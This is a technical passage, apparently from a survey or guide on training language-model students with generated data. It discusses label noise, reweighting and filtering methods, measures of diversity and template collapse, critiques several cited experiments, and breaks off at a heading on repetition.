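SunGen's reported gain of 12.6 points on IMDb is probably too high. Ye and colleagues got 79.8% with the same kind of LSTM, the same generator and the same number of unweighted reviews, and the gain over that baseline is 4.3 points. SunGen also learned its weights on a million reviews and picked 200,000 of them, while the unweighted student had only 200,000 to start with. On the same million reviews, weighting gained 8.3 points.

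Gao and colleagues also ran SunGen with human-labelled validation data and ordinary cross-entropy in step 3. The LSTM then reached 82.3% on IMDb, compared with 84.1% when the validation data was generated. Generated validation data also gave higher accuracy on Yelp and on another set of film reviews, but slightly lower accuracy on Amazon. They conclude that noisy validation data works as well as clean data for setting the weights. But the human-labelled set had only 1,000 examples, so the test shows only that many noisy examples can match a few clean ones.

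It isn't clear that SunGen works mainly by removing wrong labels. On IMDb it did remove many. The share of labels that passed the check rose from 75.9% to 82.3%, and among the 10,000 reviews with the lowest weights it was under 5%. On Amazon and Yelp, however, the selected data were less often correct than the full set:

| Labels that pass the check | IMDb | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generated reviews | 75.86% | 93.58% | 94.47% |
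| SunGen's selection | 82.27% | 88.87% | 90.78% |
| 10,000 highest weights | 86.00% | 84.20% | 85.33% |
| 10,000 lowest weights | 4.57% | 61.50% | 44.66% |

The LSTM still gained about four points on each. Gao and colleagues attribute this to SunGen dropping easy, redundant reviews and keeping harder ones, which are more informative but more often mislabeled. The checking classifier may also make more mistakes on hard reviews, so the true error rate of the selected data could be lower than measured, though it would still be far from zero.

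Simpler ways of finding noise lowered accuracy on Amazon. Keeping the reviews whose labels the student predicted most confidently cut it from 80.5% to 70.4%, though it raised IMDb accuracy to 80.0%. Co-Teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss samples for each other, lost seven points on Amazon and gained one on IMDb. Both methods rely on wrong labels having a higher loss or lower confidence than correct ones. When Gao and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in a set of human-written reviews, the losses of correct and wrong labels largely overlapped.

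### Label smoothing and temporal ensembling

These two methods change the student's training targets and need no learned weights. Meng and colleagues used both in SuperGen (2022) and FewGen (2023).

Label smoothing replaces a fully certain target with a slightly uncertain one. With $K$ labels and a smoothing weight $\epsilon$, the target for label $j$ is

$$q_j = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[j=y] + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

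and the student minimises $-\sum_j q_j \ln p_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two labels, the target is 0.95 for the given label and 0.05 for the other. These are the average targets a student would see if someone flipped 5% of the labels at random.

The student turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The gradient on the given label's logit is $p_y - q_y$. Without smoothing this is $p_y - 1$, which never reaches zero, so the gap between the two logits can grow for as long as training lasts. With smoothing it reaches zero at $p_y = 0.95$, where the gap is

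$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$$

Label smoothing with a target of 0.95 limits the student's confidence but doesn't change which label it favours. If the student gives a wrong label a probability of 0.01, smoothing only reduces the size of the gradient on that label's logit from 0.99 to 0.94. The student can still memorise wrong labels, but it then predicts them with 95% confidence instead of nearly 100%.

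Temporal ensembling uses the fact that students tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual errors. It keeps a running average of the student's predictions for each training sample and penalises the student for moving away from it. After the $t$-th update, with new predictions $p$,

$$\hat z_t = \gamma\,\hat z_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,p, \qquad \bar z_t = \frac{\hat z_t}{1-\gamma^t}$$

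The division corrects for starting the average at zero. The training loss becomes

$$-\sum_j q_j \ln p_j + \lambda \sum_j \bar z_j \ln \frac{\bar z_j}{p_j}$$

where the second term is the KL divergence from the average to the current predictions. SuperGen updates the average every 100 batches with $\gamma = 0.8$, and raises $\lambda$ gradually to 10 over the first ten updates, since early predictions are poor. It also uses the average as a filter. Until the next update, the student trains only on samples whose given label has an average probability above 0.8.

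Suppose a review has the wrong label, and the student gives that label probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 at the first three updates. The corrected average is then 0.13. If the student memorises the label and gives it 0.9 at the fourth update, the average rises only to 0.39, so the review stays out of training and the penalty pulls the prediction back. A correctly labelled review can also miss the threshold at first, but it returns once the student is confident in its label.

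Both papers report what happens without each method, using scores averaged over seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. One of these tasks, CoLA, is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

| | SuperGen, all seven | SuperGen, without CoLA | FewGen, all seven | FewGen, without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.4 | 75.5 | 72.8 | 78.3 |
| No label smoothing | 65.2 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
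| No temporal ensembling | 65.3 | 72.3 | 69.6 | 75.5 |

Most of the benefit of label smoothing in SuperGen comes from CoLA, where the score fell from 32.7 to 9.5 without it. This makes smoothing look as valuable as temporal ensembling overall, but CoLA is unusual because SuperGen gets its ungrammatical sentences by making the generator's sampling nearly random. On the other six tasks, smoothing adds about one point in SuperGen and half a point in FewGen, which is within the variation between runs on several of them. Temporal ensembling adds about three points in both. Neither paper tests temporal ensembling's filter separately from its penalty, so it's unclear which of them produces the gain.

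FewGen trains the student first on 16 real examples per label and then on the generated ones. Mixing the two sets instead lowered the average score from 72.8 to 67.3, even though each real example was repeated 100 times. One likely reason is that starting with real examples gives the student better early predictions, which temporal ensembling then preserves.

Gao and colleagues tried both methods on their LSTM. On IMDb, Amazon and Yelp, smoothing added 1.1 to 1.7 points and temporal ensembling added 0.9 to 2.6, much less than SunGen did. But both methods take far less compute, since they need only one training run instead of SunGen's fifty rounds.

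Neither method corrects a mistake that the generator makes consistently, because the student learns it early and the running average already contains it. If most sarcastic reviews have the wrong label, the filter will tend to keep the mislabeled ones and drop the few that are labeled correctly.

### Filtering with an outside check

A developer can also remove bad samples before training. The check can be a person, a program that runs generated code, or another model. Two numbers describe how good it is: the share of correct samples that it keeps, $\phi$, and the share of wrong samples that it keeps, $\psi$. If a fraction $r$ of the samples are wrong, then after filtering the wrong fraction is

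$$\frac{r\psi}{r\psi + (1-r)\phi}$$

This is below one half whenever

$$r < r^* = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

As described earlier, Feng and colleagues showed that linear classifiers learn the truth from unfiltered data only if fewer than half the labels are wrong. That result is the special case $\psi/\phi = 1$. They proved that a filter moves this limit from one half to $r^*$. The table applies the formulas to generated data in which 24% of the labels are wrong.

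| Correct samples kept | Wrong samples kept | Wrong after filtering | Samples discarded | $r^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 24.0% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 50% | 13.8% | 13% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 30% | 9.5% | 24% | 0.75 |
| 60% | 5% | 2.6% | 53% | 0.92 |

So a check can be quite poor and still help. The strict check in the last row leaves the cleanest data, but it discards 40% of the correct samples, and that 40% is unlikely to be random. Suppose that sarcastic reviews make up 5% of the correct samples, and that a check keeps 40% of them but 95% of the rest. Their share drops to 2.2%. Filtering can therefore widen the distribution gap while it cleans the labels. It also can't restore missing content, as explained earlier, or remove generator habits, because each review passes the check individually. Accounting for similarity between the surviving samples requires a different selection method.

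In their eigenvalue experiment, Feng and colleagues tested how good a check must be by starting from a perfect one and letting a random share of the wrong answers through. With ten million samples, the student overtook its generator once $r^*$ passed about 0.65, when the check still let through about 54% of the wrong answers. They call this threshold close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but that rate was about 80%. By the formula above, roughly two thirds of the student's training answers were still wrong at that point. The theorem assumes that all wrong answers to a problem are the same, as they must be with two labels. Wrong eigenvalues can differ, and many are near misses, so they probably do less harm.

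The generator's own probabilities were a poor way to select its most accurate answers. When Feng and colleagues generated 50 candidates per matrix, the best candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate the generator rated most probable was that accurate for only 19%.

A stronger model isn't always a better check. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, and had it summarise all the articles. They then selected summaries in three ways and trained new students on them:

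- Keeping the eighth closest to the human summaries gave better students than training on the human summaries of every article. This selection needs the human summaries, so it is a benchmark and not a practical method.
- Keeping the summaries that Llama-2 itself found most probable gave students better than the generator.
- Keeping the summaries that a fine-tuned Llama-3 found most probable was about as good as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2.

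The check might have worked better if Llama-3 had been asked to judge the summaries in words. The result still shows that developers should measure how well a check works before relying on it.

SuperGen also selects texts by the generator's own probabilities, and its average fell from 69.4 to 65.1 without this step. These findings are consistent with the eigenvalue result because the generator was choosing between different things. In the eigenvalue test it chose among answers to the same question, while in the other two it chose which texts or articles to keep and could favour the ones it handled well. That advantage shrinks as the developer keeps more of the pool. SuperGen's student got slightly worse when the training set grew to 10,000 texts, probably because the set then included lower-ranked ones.

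The hand check described earlier can measure $\phi$ and $\psi$ before any training. If 48 of 200 hand-checked samples are wrong and the filter keeps 14 of those 48, $\psi$ is about 29%, with a standard error of 6.6 points. This estimate is imprecise, but good enough to tell a useful filter from one that keeps wrong samples almost as often as correct ones.

### Wrong labels from current generators

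In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), Khan and Misri used Qwen3.8-27B to write short messages, mostly of the kind a support desk receives. Each was written to fit a given answer to a question, such as which department should handle it. A model then saw only the message and the possible answers and had to choose one. Khan and Misri discarded the message if the model's choice differed from the intended answer. After this filtering, an independent model from another family disagreed with only 3.5% of the labels in the held-out set.

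Khan and Misri fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter student on 2,818 of these messages and then added wrong labels on purpose. They picked the wrong labels either at random or by choosing the one the student was most likely to confuse with the right label.

| Labels replaced | Kind of error | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | −0.2 points |
| 20% | Random | −3.4 points |
| 40% | Random | −8.7 points |
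| 20% | Likely confusion | −7.4 points |

Each row is a single run, and the interval for the first row is −1.7 to +1.4 points. Random errors caused much smaller losses than the 37 points that a small Qwen2 model lost with 40% wrong labels in the sentiment task described earlier. The number of possible answers may explain much of the difference. With two labels and 40% errors, the correct label leads by only 60 to 40. Some of Khan and Misri's questions have twelve possible answers, so random errors give each wrong answer less than 4% of the labels.

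Wrong labels that come from likely confusions do more damage than random ones because they all give the same wrong answer, and they are also harder to find afterwards. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested a method for detecting wrong labels using only the trained model. On photographs of 1,000 species with 40% of the labels wrong, the method found 97% of the random errors but only 49% of those that swapped a species for a related one.

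Some of the errors that survive a second pass seem to be likely confusions. In 16 of the 33 cases where the independent model picked a different answer from a list, it picked the likely confusion. From their noise tests, Khan and Misri estimate that 3.5% wrong labels would lower the student's score by about 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were all likely confusions. Their student was wrong on 13% of the held-out items, so label noise explains little of its remaining error.

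Wrong labels are therefore probably no longer the main problem for ordinary classification with a current generator and a blind second pass. The evidence is narrow, however, because the test messages came from the same generator as the training messages, so the experiment can't show how well the student would classify real ones. A second pass also can't catch mistakes that both models make, and these may be more common in tasks such as QNLI. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that, on real test data, simple classifiers trained on text from several language models matched classifiers trained on real data on at least one task, though not on all.

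Khan and Misri didn't try SunGen, label smoothing or temporal ensembling. Methods that just suppress wrong labels can gain little when only 3.5% of the labels are wrong. SunGen might still help, because it gained about four points on Amazon and Yelp, where only around 6% of the labels had failed the check.

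## Measuring and controlling variety in generated data

A developer has to compare samples with one another to find the patterns that a generator repeats. In *VOYAGER*, Amballa, Saidutta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 500 maths questions for schoolchildren from one simple prompt. Measured by the Vendi score, which is explained below, the questions were about as varied as three completely different ones.

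### Why generators repeat themselves

A developer who sends the same prompt 500 times gets 500 independent draws from one distribution. If there is a three-quarters probability that a text starts with a particular word, about 375 of the samples will start with it. Raising the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely at each step, but the most likely first word stays the same. For the maths questions, a temperature of 2 raised the Vendi score only from 3.0 to 3.6. More random sampling also produces more wrong labels, as described earlier.

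The distribution is narrow partly because of how developers finish training chat models. El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, cite earlier work that attributes this to a typicality bias. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so training on their ratings pushes the model towards stereotyped output. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared human answers to a set of about 15,000 questions and instructions with answers from twelve language models. The models' answers were about three times as long, yet their vocabulary grew more slowly as the amount of text increased.

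An opening such as "Unfortunately", the shortcut from the earlier film-review example, can mislead a classifier. Suppose 30% of generated negative reviews and 1% of generated positive ones begin with it. The word then multiplies the odds of a negative review by 30. If the shares among human reviews are 3% and 1%, the correct factor is 3, so a classifier that relies on the word will overstate the odds tenfold. It may also learn less from the rest of the review. A language model trained on such text soon predicts the opening almost perfectly. After that, those tokens contribute almost nothing to its training, and the model tends to begin its own answers in the same way.

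Variety acts as regularisation because it weakens these links. Suppose the same content appears in $m$ forms, and each sample's effect on the student is the sum of a part due to content and a part due to form. The content parts point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to $m$. If the forms are unrelated, their parts mostly point in different directions, so their sum grows only like $\sqrt{m}$. Using 16 unrelated forms therefore makes the effect of content four times larger relative to that of form, while using 16 samples in the same form leaves the ratio unchanged.

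For a classifier, the forms also have to be independent of the label. If a generator used forty openings for complaints and forty different ones for praise, the dataset would look varied, but the student could still learn all eighty and predict the label from the opening alone.

Style and topic can also vary separately. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, point out that ordinary rephrases of a document differ in style but mostly repeat the same topics. EntiGraph, a method that prompts a model to write about how the people and things in a document relate to one another, covers more topics but in much the same style.

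### Four measures on a toy set

Take four generated reviews:

1. Unfortunately the plot drags badly
2. Unfortunately the plot drags throughout
3. Wooden acting ruins every scene
4. Wooden acting ruins every joke

The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct openings, for example the first ten characters of each text. This set of reviews has two distinct openings, each used in half of the reviews.

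Self-BLEU is the measure of overlap from the earlier comparison of sampling methods. For each text, it takes the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in another text, and computes their geometric mean. (There is also a penalty for short texts, which doesn't apply here because all four are the same length.) In the first review, four of the five words, three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two four-word sequences also occur in the second. The score is

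$$\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/4} = 0.2^{1/4} \approx 0.67$$

The other three reviews have the same score, so Self-BLEU for the set is 0.67.

Mean embedding similarity is meant to measure how close texts are in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts. If the similarity is 0.8 between reviews 1 and 2, 0.8 between reviews 3 and 4, and 0 for the other four pairs, the mean is $1.6/6 \approx 0.27$.

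The Vendi score estimates how many completely different texts would be as varied as the set. It starts from the matrix $K$ of similarities between all $n$ texts, with ones on the diagonal. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1, the score is

$$V = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

Four identical texts score 1 and four unrelated ones score 4. For the toy set, the eigenvalues are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, so $V \approx 2.8$.

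All four measures have limits. Counting openings ignores the rest of each text. Self-BLEU misses paraphrases, such as a hundred reviews that all criticize a slow plot in different words. It also tends to rise with the number of texts, because each text has more others to overlap with, so comparisons need samples of equal size. Mean similarity can be the same for clusters of near-copies as for evenly spread texts. If all six pairs in the toy set had a similarity of 0.27, the mean would not change, but the Vendi score would be 3.6. The Vendi score depends on the embedding model. If that model mainly captures topic, 500 texts on different topics will get a high score even if they all follow one template.

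None of these measures uses any real text, either. Random strings of words would do well on most of them.

### Measuring variety against real text

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) compares generated texts with a reference set. Fidelity is high if each generated text is close to some reference text. Diversity is high if the generated texts cover the whole reference set in the right proportions.

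Both metrics use distances between embeddings. Let $N$ be the average distance from a generated text to its nearest reference text. Let $W$ be the average distance when the generated texts have to be matched with all the reference texts, each getting its fair share, in the cheapest possible way. (This is the optimal transport or Wasserstein distance.) Let $\kappa$ be the average distance between two randomly drawn reference texts. Then

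$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}$$

For example, suppose the texts are points on a line, with two reference texts at 0 and 10. Two random draws from the reference set pick different texts half the time, so $\kappa = 5$.

| Generated texts at | $N$ | $W$ | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
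| −5 and 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

In the second row, $W$ is higher because one of the two texts has to move to the reference text at 10. The texts in the third row are the furthest apart, so they would score highest on a measure of variety that uses no reference. Their low fidelity shows that the extra spread lies outside the real data.

Wang and colleagues tested the metrics on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with about 7,500 for training. They built seven datasets, each using between 0.1% and 10% of the training problems as seeds, and had GPT-4.1 write new problems with a similar structure. Each dataset was about the size of the original training set, so the number of rewrites per seed ranged from 999 with the fewest seeds to 9 with the most. A newer GPT model wrote the solutions. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K's separate test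 set.

Across the seven datasets, accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 with diversity and −0.67 with fidelity, though the correlation with fidelity isn't statistically significant with so few datasets. A student trained on one rewrite of every training problem did better than one trained on the original problems, but the new solutions may explain the difference.

Because Wang and colleagues changed only the number of seeds, this is good evidence that repeatedly rewriting a few problems limits a student. It is weaker evidence for the metric, because diversity and accuracy both rose with the number of seeds, so counting the seeds might have predicted accuracy about as well. A harder test would compare datasets from different generators, where no such count exists. Wang and colleagues also used generated rewrites as the reference set so that the generator's style wouldn't affect the scores, but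 this means the fidelity scores don't measure how far the data is from human text.

### Template collapse and the FinePhrase comparison

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of generators in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the work behind FinePhrase, an open dataset of rephrased web pages. They had six generators, with roughly one to two billion parameters each, rewrite web pages as maths problems, FAQs, tables and tutorials. For each combination of generator and format, they trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter student on 21 billion tokens, half rephrased and half ordinary web text, and scored it on twelve benchmarks. A student trained only on DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset, scored 13.77.

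They also checked 10,000 outputs per generator from the maths prompt. An opening here means the first ten characters.

| Generator | Average student score | Distinct openings | Share with the commonest opening | Correct equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 32% | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 37% | 71.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 12% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 25% | 71.6% |
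| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 36% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 76% | 78.9% |

Qwen 3 followed the instructions best and had the most accurate arithmetic, but 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:", and its students had the lowest average score. SmolLM2 was much less reliable, yet its students had the highest average score. In a separate check of 1,000 outputs per model, only 68% of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution, compared with 100% of Qwen 3's. In the larger check, 23% of SmolLM2's supposed maths problems contained no digits. Niklaus and colleagues blame the low score of Qwen 3's students on template collapse, in which a generator's output is so uniform that the student soon has little left to learn from it. They also report a correlation of −0.29 between consistent formatting and student performance, with $p < 0.01$.

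These results don't establish that variety is the cause. Falcon 3 came second with only 476 distinct openings, while Gemma 3 had almost as many as SmolLM2 and came fifth. Across the six generators, the rank correlation between distinct openings and student score is 0.49, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. The last four scores are also so close that their order may be noise, since scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49 in repeated runs where only the random seeds changed. The student score also averages four formats, while the openings come only from the maths prompt.

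The correlation of −0.29 is weak and corresponds to about 8% of the variation in performance. A correlation that weak needs about 80 observations to reach $p < 0.01$, so the calculation must include many more than one observation per generator. If many of those observations share a generator or a prompt, they aren't independent, and the p-value is too small.

SmolLM2's lead has other plausible explanations. Its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks, which Niklaus and colleagues cite as a likely reason for its success. Just over half of its lead over Qwen 3 comes from one benchmark, SQuAD v2, which tests a model's ability to answer questions about a passage. When SmolLM2 did not follow the maths instruction, it sometimes wrote an ordinary question and answer about the page. In one published example, the question is who the architect Paul Revere Williams was. Such outputs make the dataset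 more varied, but they also give a model trained on them practice at the kind of task SQuAD tests.

Counts of shared openings also depend heavily on how much text is compared. In the check of 1,000 outputs, SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times, but in the check of 10,000, almost a third of its outputs shared their first ten characters. The smaller check presumably compared longer openings. To test directly whether a shared opening harms the student, one could delete "Problem:" from Qwen 3's outputs, or replace it with varied openings, and train the student again. If the score didn't change, the opening itself was harmless, and any damage came from deeper uniformity or something else.

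Larger generators didn't generally help. With the maths prompt, the 1.2-billion-parameter student scored 13.80 with the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 as the generator, 15.31 with the 1-billion version and 14.76 with the 27-billion version. A 6.2-billion-parameter student scored 16.85 with the 1-billion generator and 16.69 with the 27-billion one. But with a complicated prompt that asks the generator to plan before rewriting, a 4-billion generator beat the 1-billion one by 0.9 points.

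This finding may not hold when the aim is to teach a student model the facts in a small set of documents. In that setting, Han and colleagues found that replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one improved results by 4.5% on average for rewritten documents, but by only 0.1% for questions and answers.

### Ways to widen variety

The developer can vary the topic, length, style or intended reader from one prompt to the next. El-Hajjami and Salinesi generated software requirements using all 72 combinations of two levels of detail, four sources, three formats and three industries. In their earlier work, data from this kind of prompt was still less varied than real data. Amballa and colleagues had the generator list ten topics and then write one maths question on each, which raised the Vendi score from 3.0 to 8.7. Asking only for diverse questions lowered it to 1.7,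 although the same request helped with sentences about sport. Every label should use the same attributes in the same proportions, because otherwise the model can learn to predict the label from the attributes.

If the generator writes twenty items in response to one prompt, repetition is less likely because the earlier items are part of the context for the later ones. El-Hajjami and Salinesi compared this with generating one item per prompt on four tasks of classifying software requirements. They generated 500 examples per label with GPT-4.1 nano, trained a BERT classifier on them and tested it on real requirements.

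| Task | F1, one per prompt | F1, twenty per prompt | F1, twenty per prompt, optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security or not | 0.325 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Quality or not | 0.430 | 0.590 | 0.609 |
| Functional or not | 0.365 | 0.425 | 0.750 |
| Type of defect | 0.414 | 0.526 | 0.448 |

Generating twenty items per prompt gave better students on every task, reduced repeated phrases by about a quarter, and needed only a twentieth as many calls to the generator. The size of the gains is less certain. On the security task, always answering "not security" would score about 0.49, and the 44-point gain starts from a student that scored below that. On the functional task, even the student trained with twenty items per prompt scored below a constant answer. The defects dataset has only 131 real examples, so the test set had about 40.

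The last column gives results for prompts that a language model repeatedly revised to make the generated samples less similar. Phrases became more varied on all four tasks, but two student models got worse. Average embedding similarity, which the revisions were supposed to reduce, hardly changed over the full datasets. Revising prompts for variety can therefore change a dataset in ways that the target measure doesn't capture, so a developer needs to test the result on real data.

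Rewriting real documents can bring in topics that the generator might not produce by itself. In the FinePhrase experiments, students trained entirely on rewritten web pages scored between 12.3 and 15.2, while a student trained on Cosmopedia, which a generator wrote from scratch, scored 10.3. The generators and the subject matter also differed, so rewriting may not account for the whole gap. Rewrites vary only as much as their sources do, which is why the number of seed problems mattered so much in the GSM8K experiment.

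Mixing several generators can help if they have different faults. In the earlier four-outcome example, the generator's probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01) gave a floor of 0.066 nats. A second generator with probabilities (0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05) would have a floor of 0.078 nats. An equal mixture of the two has a floor of 0.046 nats, lower than either. In general, the mixture's floor is never higher than the average of the separate floors, but it can be higher than that of the best generator. Mixing also doesn't remove faults that the generators share. Both generators here produce too little of outcome C, so the mixture does too.

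Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models on answers from one language model, four language models, or people, and measured average perplexity on held-out human answers. The models that generated the answers were small (about 7 to 10 billion parameters), medium (70 to 123 billion), or large (including Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o).

| Fine-tuning data | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
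| None | 8.33 | 5.94 |
| One small generator | 11.04 | 6.88 |
| Four small generators | 6.88 | 5.11 |
| One medium generator | – | 5.86 |
| Four medium generators | – | 4.42 |
| One large generator | – | 5.71 |
| Four large generators | – | 4.86 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 3.68 |

Data from four generators beat data from one in every comparison, and human answers beat both. With data from a single small generator, both student models became worse at predicting human text than they were before fine-tuning.

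However, the single generator was always a Llama 3.1 model. For the 8B student, it was the student's own starting model, so the student trained on its own output. The benefit could therefore come from using text from other models rather than from combining four sources. Schaffelder and Gatt would have needed to train students on each of the other generators alone to tell these explanations apart. Their results do support avoiding the student's own model family as the only source.

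**Choosing samples that enlarge the covered volume.** Voyager, the method that Amballa and colleagues developed, keeps only samples that differ enough from earlier ones. It measures the variety of a set by the determinant of its similarity matrix, which is the square of the volume that the texts' vectors span. For two texts with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$. That is 0.96 when $s = 0.2$, but only 0.36 when $s = 0.8$. The procedure is:

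1. Generate ten items from the current prompt.
2. Compare each item with up to ten anchor texts that represent the dataset so far, and keep it only if it would add enough volume to them.
3. Give a language model the rejected items and ask how to change the prompt to avoid more like them.
4. Choose a new set of anchors and up to three revised prompts, favouring ones that differ from each other, and repeat until the dataset is large enough.

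Voyager compares each new item only with the anchors, because comparing it with the whole dataset would soon become slow. For 500 maths questions, Voyager's Vendi score was 18.8, compared with 8.7 for listing topics first and 3.0 for the plain prompt. Voyager made 399 calls to a language model, while listing topics first took 550 and the plain prompt took 50.

Amballa and colleagues then fine-tuned students on questions from Voyager and from the plain prompt, with GPT-4 writing all the answers. With 1,000 questions, Gemma 7B's accuracy on the GSM8K test was 45.7% for Voyager and 35.7% for the plain prompt, while Gemma 2B's was 16.4% and 13.1%. With only 500 Voyager questions, Gemma 7B scored 42.8%, clearly better than with 1,000 plain-prompt questions, and Gemma 2B scored 12.9%. Gemma 7B's ten-point gain with 1,000 questions is too large to be explained by the sampling of test questions.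 But the researchers didn't train a student on the topic-first questions, so it isn't clear how much of the gain a developer could get just by listing topics.

**Conditioning each rewrite on a question.** Han and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B the content of 265 documents, mostly stories, from the reading test QuaLITY. They compared the trained models with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a copy of the model without this training relevant passages along with each question. RAG scored 65.3%. Models trained only on generated questions and answers, or only on generated documents, levelled off below that score, even when a 70-billion-parameter model generated the data.

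Synthetic Mixed Training, which uses an equal mixture of questions with answers and rewritten documents, reached 67.0% accuracy with 700 million generated tokens. Accuracy was still rising by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the data. Focal Rewriting adds an instruction to this method to focus each rewrite on a particular question about the document. This made the rewrites more varied in wording and meaning, and accuracy rose faster as data was added, reaching 68.2%. The advantage appeared beyond about 175 million tokens, more than 100 times the length of the original documents, as one would expect if ordinary rewrites eventually stop adding anything new.

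It is hard to know how much of this is due to variety. Mixing three kinds of generated documents barely helped, although that should also have increased variety. Adding questions and answers about medical records improved the students' results on the stories, so part of the benefit of mixing is that the student learns how to recall facts when asked. Focal Rewriting may help for a similar reason, because it steers each document towards the kind of detail that the questions cover. Conditioning every rewrite of a document on the same few questions would separate the effect of relevance from that of variety. The difference between 67.0% and 68.2% is small, so the steeper slope matters more than the final score. Extrapolating either curve far beyond 700 million tokens would be risky.

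### When variety moves away from real data

A developer can make generated data more varied by asking for more unusual content. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested whether this helps. They had a generator write five-sentence stories on topics such as horror, war and revenge, adding topics to make the sets more varied. They trained student models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on 30,000 stories at each of seven levels of variety, then measured the loss on real stories from ROCStories, a collection of short, everyday stories.

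The generated stories were more varied than the real ones, but every student trained on them had a higher loss than the same student trained on real stories. The estimated KL divergence from the real stories rose from 2.45 at the lowest level of variety to 3.02 at the highest. In a second task, the generator wrote questions and answers about real documents, and the divergence never exceeded 0.011. The generated sets were less varied than the real questions, and students trained on them also did worse than students trained on real data.

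On both tasks, loss on real data fell as the generated sets became more varied. For the stories, it fell even though the divergence was growing, so the extra variety apparently helped more than the extra divergence hurt. The claim in the paper's abstract that highly diverse generated data has a negative impact is stronger than these results support.

Other experiments in the paper do show harm. When Zhu and colleagues started with 2,000 real stories and kept adding generated ones, students got steadily worse, although the combined set was more varied than the real stories alone. When they repeated the question-answering experiment with smaller training sets, the 1-billion-parameter student improved at first as variety increased, then got worse. The best amount of variety therefore seems to depend on the student, the task and how close the generated text is to the real text.

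Their measure of variety, the share of five-word sequences that are unique, is also crude. It would give the toy set of film reviews above the maximum score of 1, because each review is a single five-word sequence and no two are identical. It would not detect a template with one changed word in every five.

### Raising variety while checking fidelity and labels

The goal is to match the variety of real data, since going beyond it may only add text that the student will never need. One way to do this is:

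1. Set aside a few hundred real texts as a reference, separate from the real held-out set.
2. Measure the reference and a pilot batch of generated texts in the same way, with equal numbers of texts of similar length. A Vendi score and a list of the commonest openings are a reasonable start. Split the reference in half and compare the halves to find out what fidelity and diversity scores real data would get.
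3. Count openings and common phrases separately for each label. If a phrase is ten times as common under one label in the generated data but only twice as common in the reference, it is a likely shortcut.
4. Make one change at a time, beginning with cheap ones. Asking for several samples per prompt costs almost nothing. Next, vary the topics and attributes in roughly their real proportions, and then try another generator or a selection method such as Voyager.
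5. Measure again. If diversity rises and fidelity holds, continue. If fidelity falls, read the texts furthest from any reference text. They may be rare but realistic cases, which are worth keeping, or they may be off-task.
6. Hand-check about 200 labels before and after the change. After any selection for novelty, check some of the most unusual samples separately, because a mislabelled or off-task text can look new precisely because something is wrong with it.
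7. Train students on the old and new data with the same number of examples and training steps, using several random seeds, and compare them on the real held-out set.

The comparison in the last step should decide whether to keep the change. If variety and fidelity both improve but the student doesn't, lack of variety probably wasn't limiting it. If the student improves while a fidelity score falls slightly, the score is less trustworthy than the student's result, because the score depends on an embedding model and a small reference set.

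## How many versions of each source document to generate and how often to repeat them

A developer with a limited set of real documents can train on them repeatedly or have a generator rephrase them. Repetition needs no generator, so it is the baseline for judging whether rephrasing is worthwhile. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), studies usually find that modest repetition can work nearly as well as training on fresh text, but further repeats help less and less. With enough repeats, the loss on held-out text starts to rise.

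### What repetition does by itself

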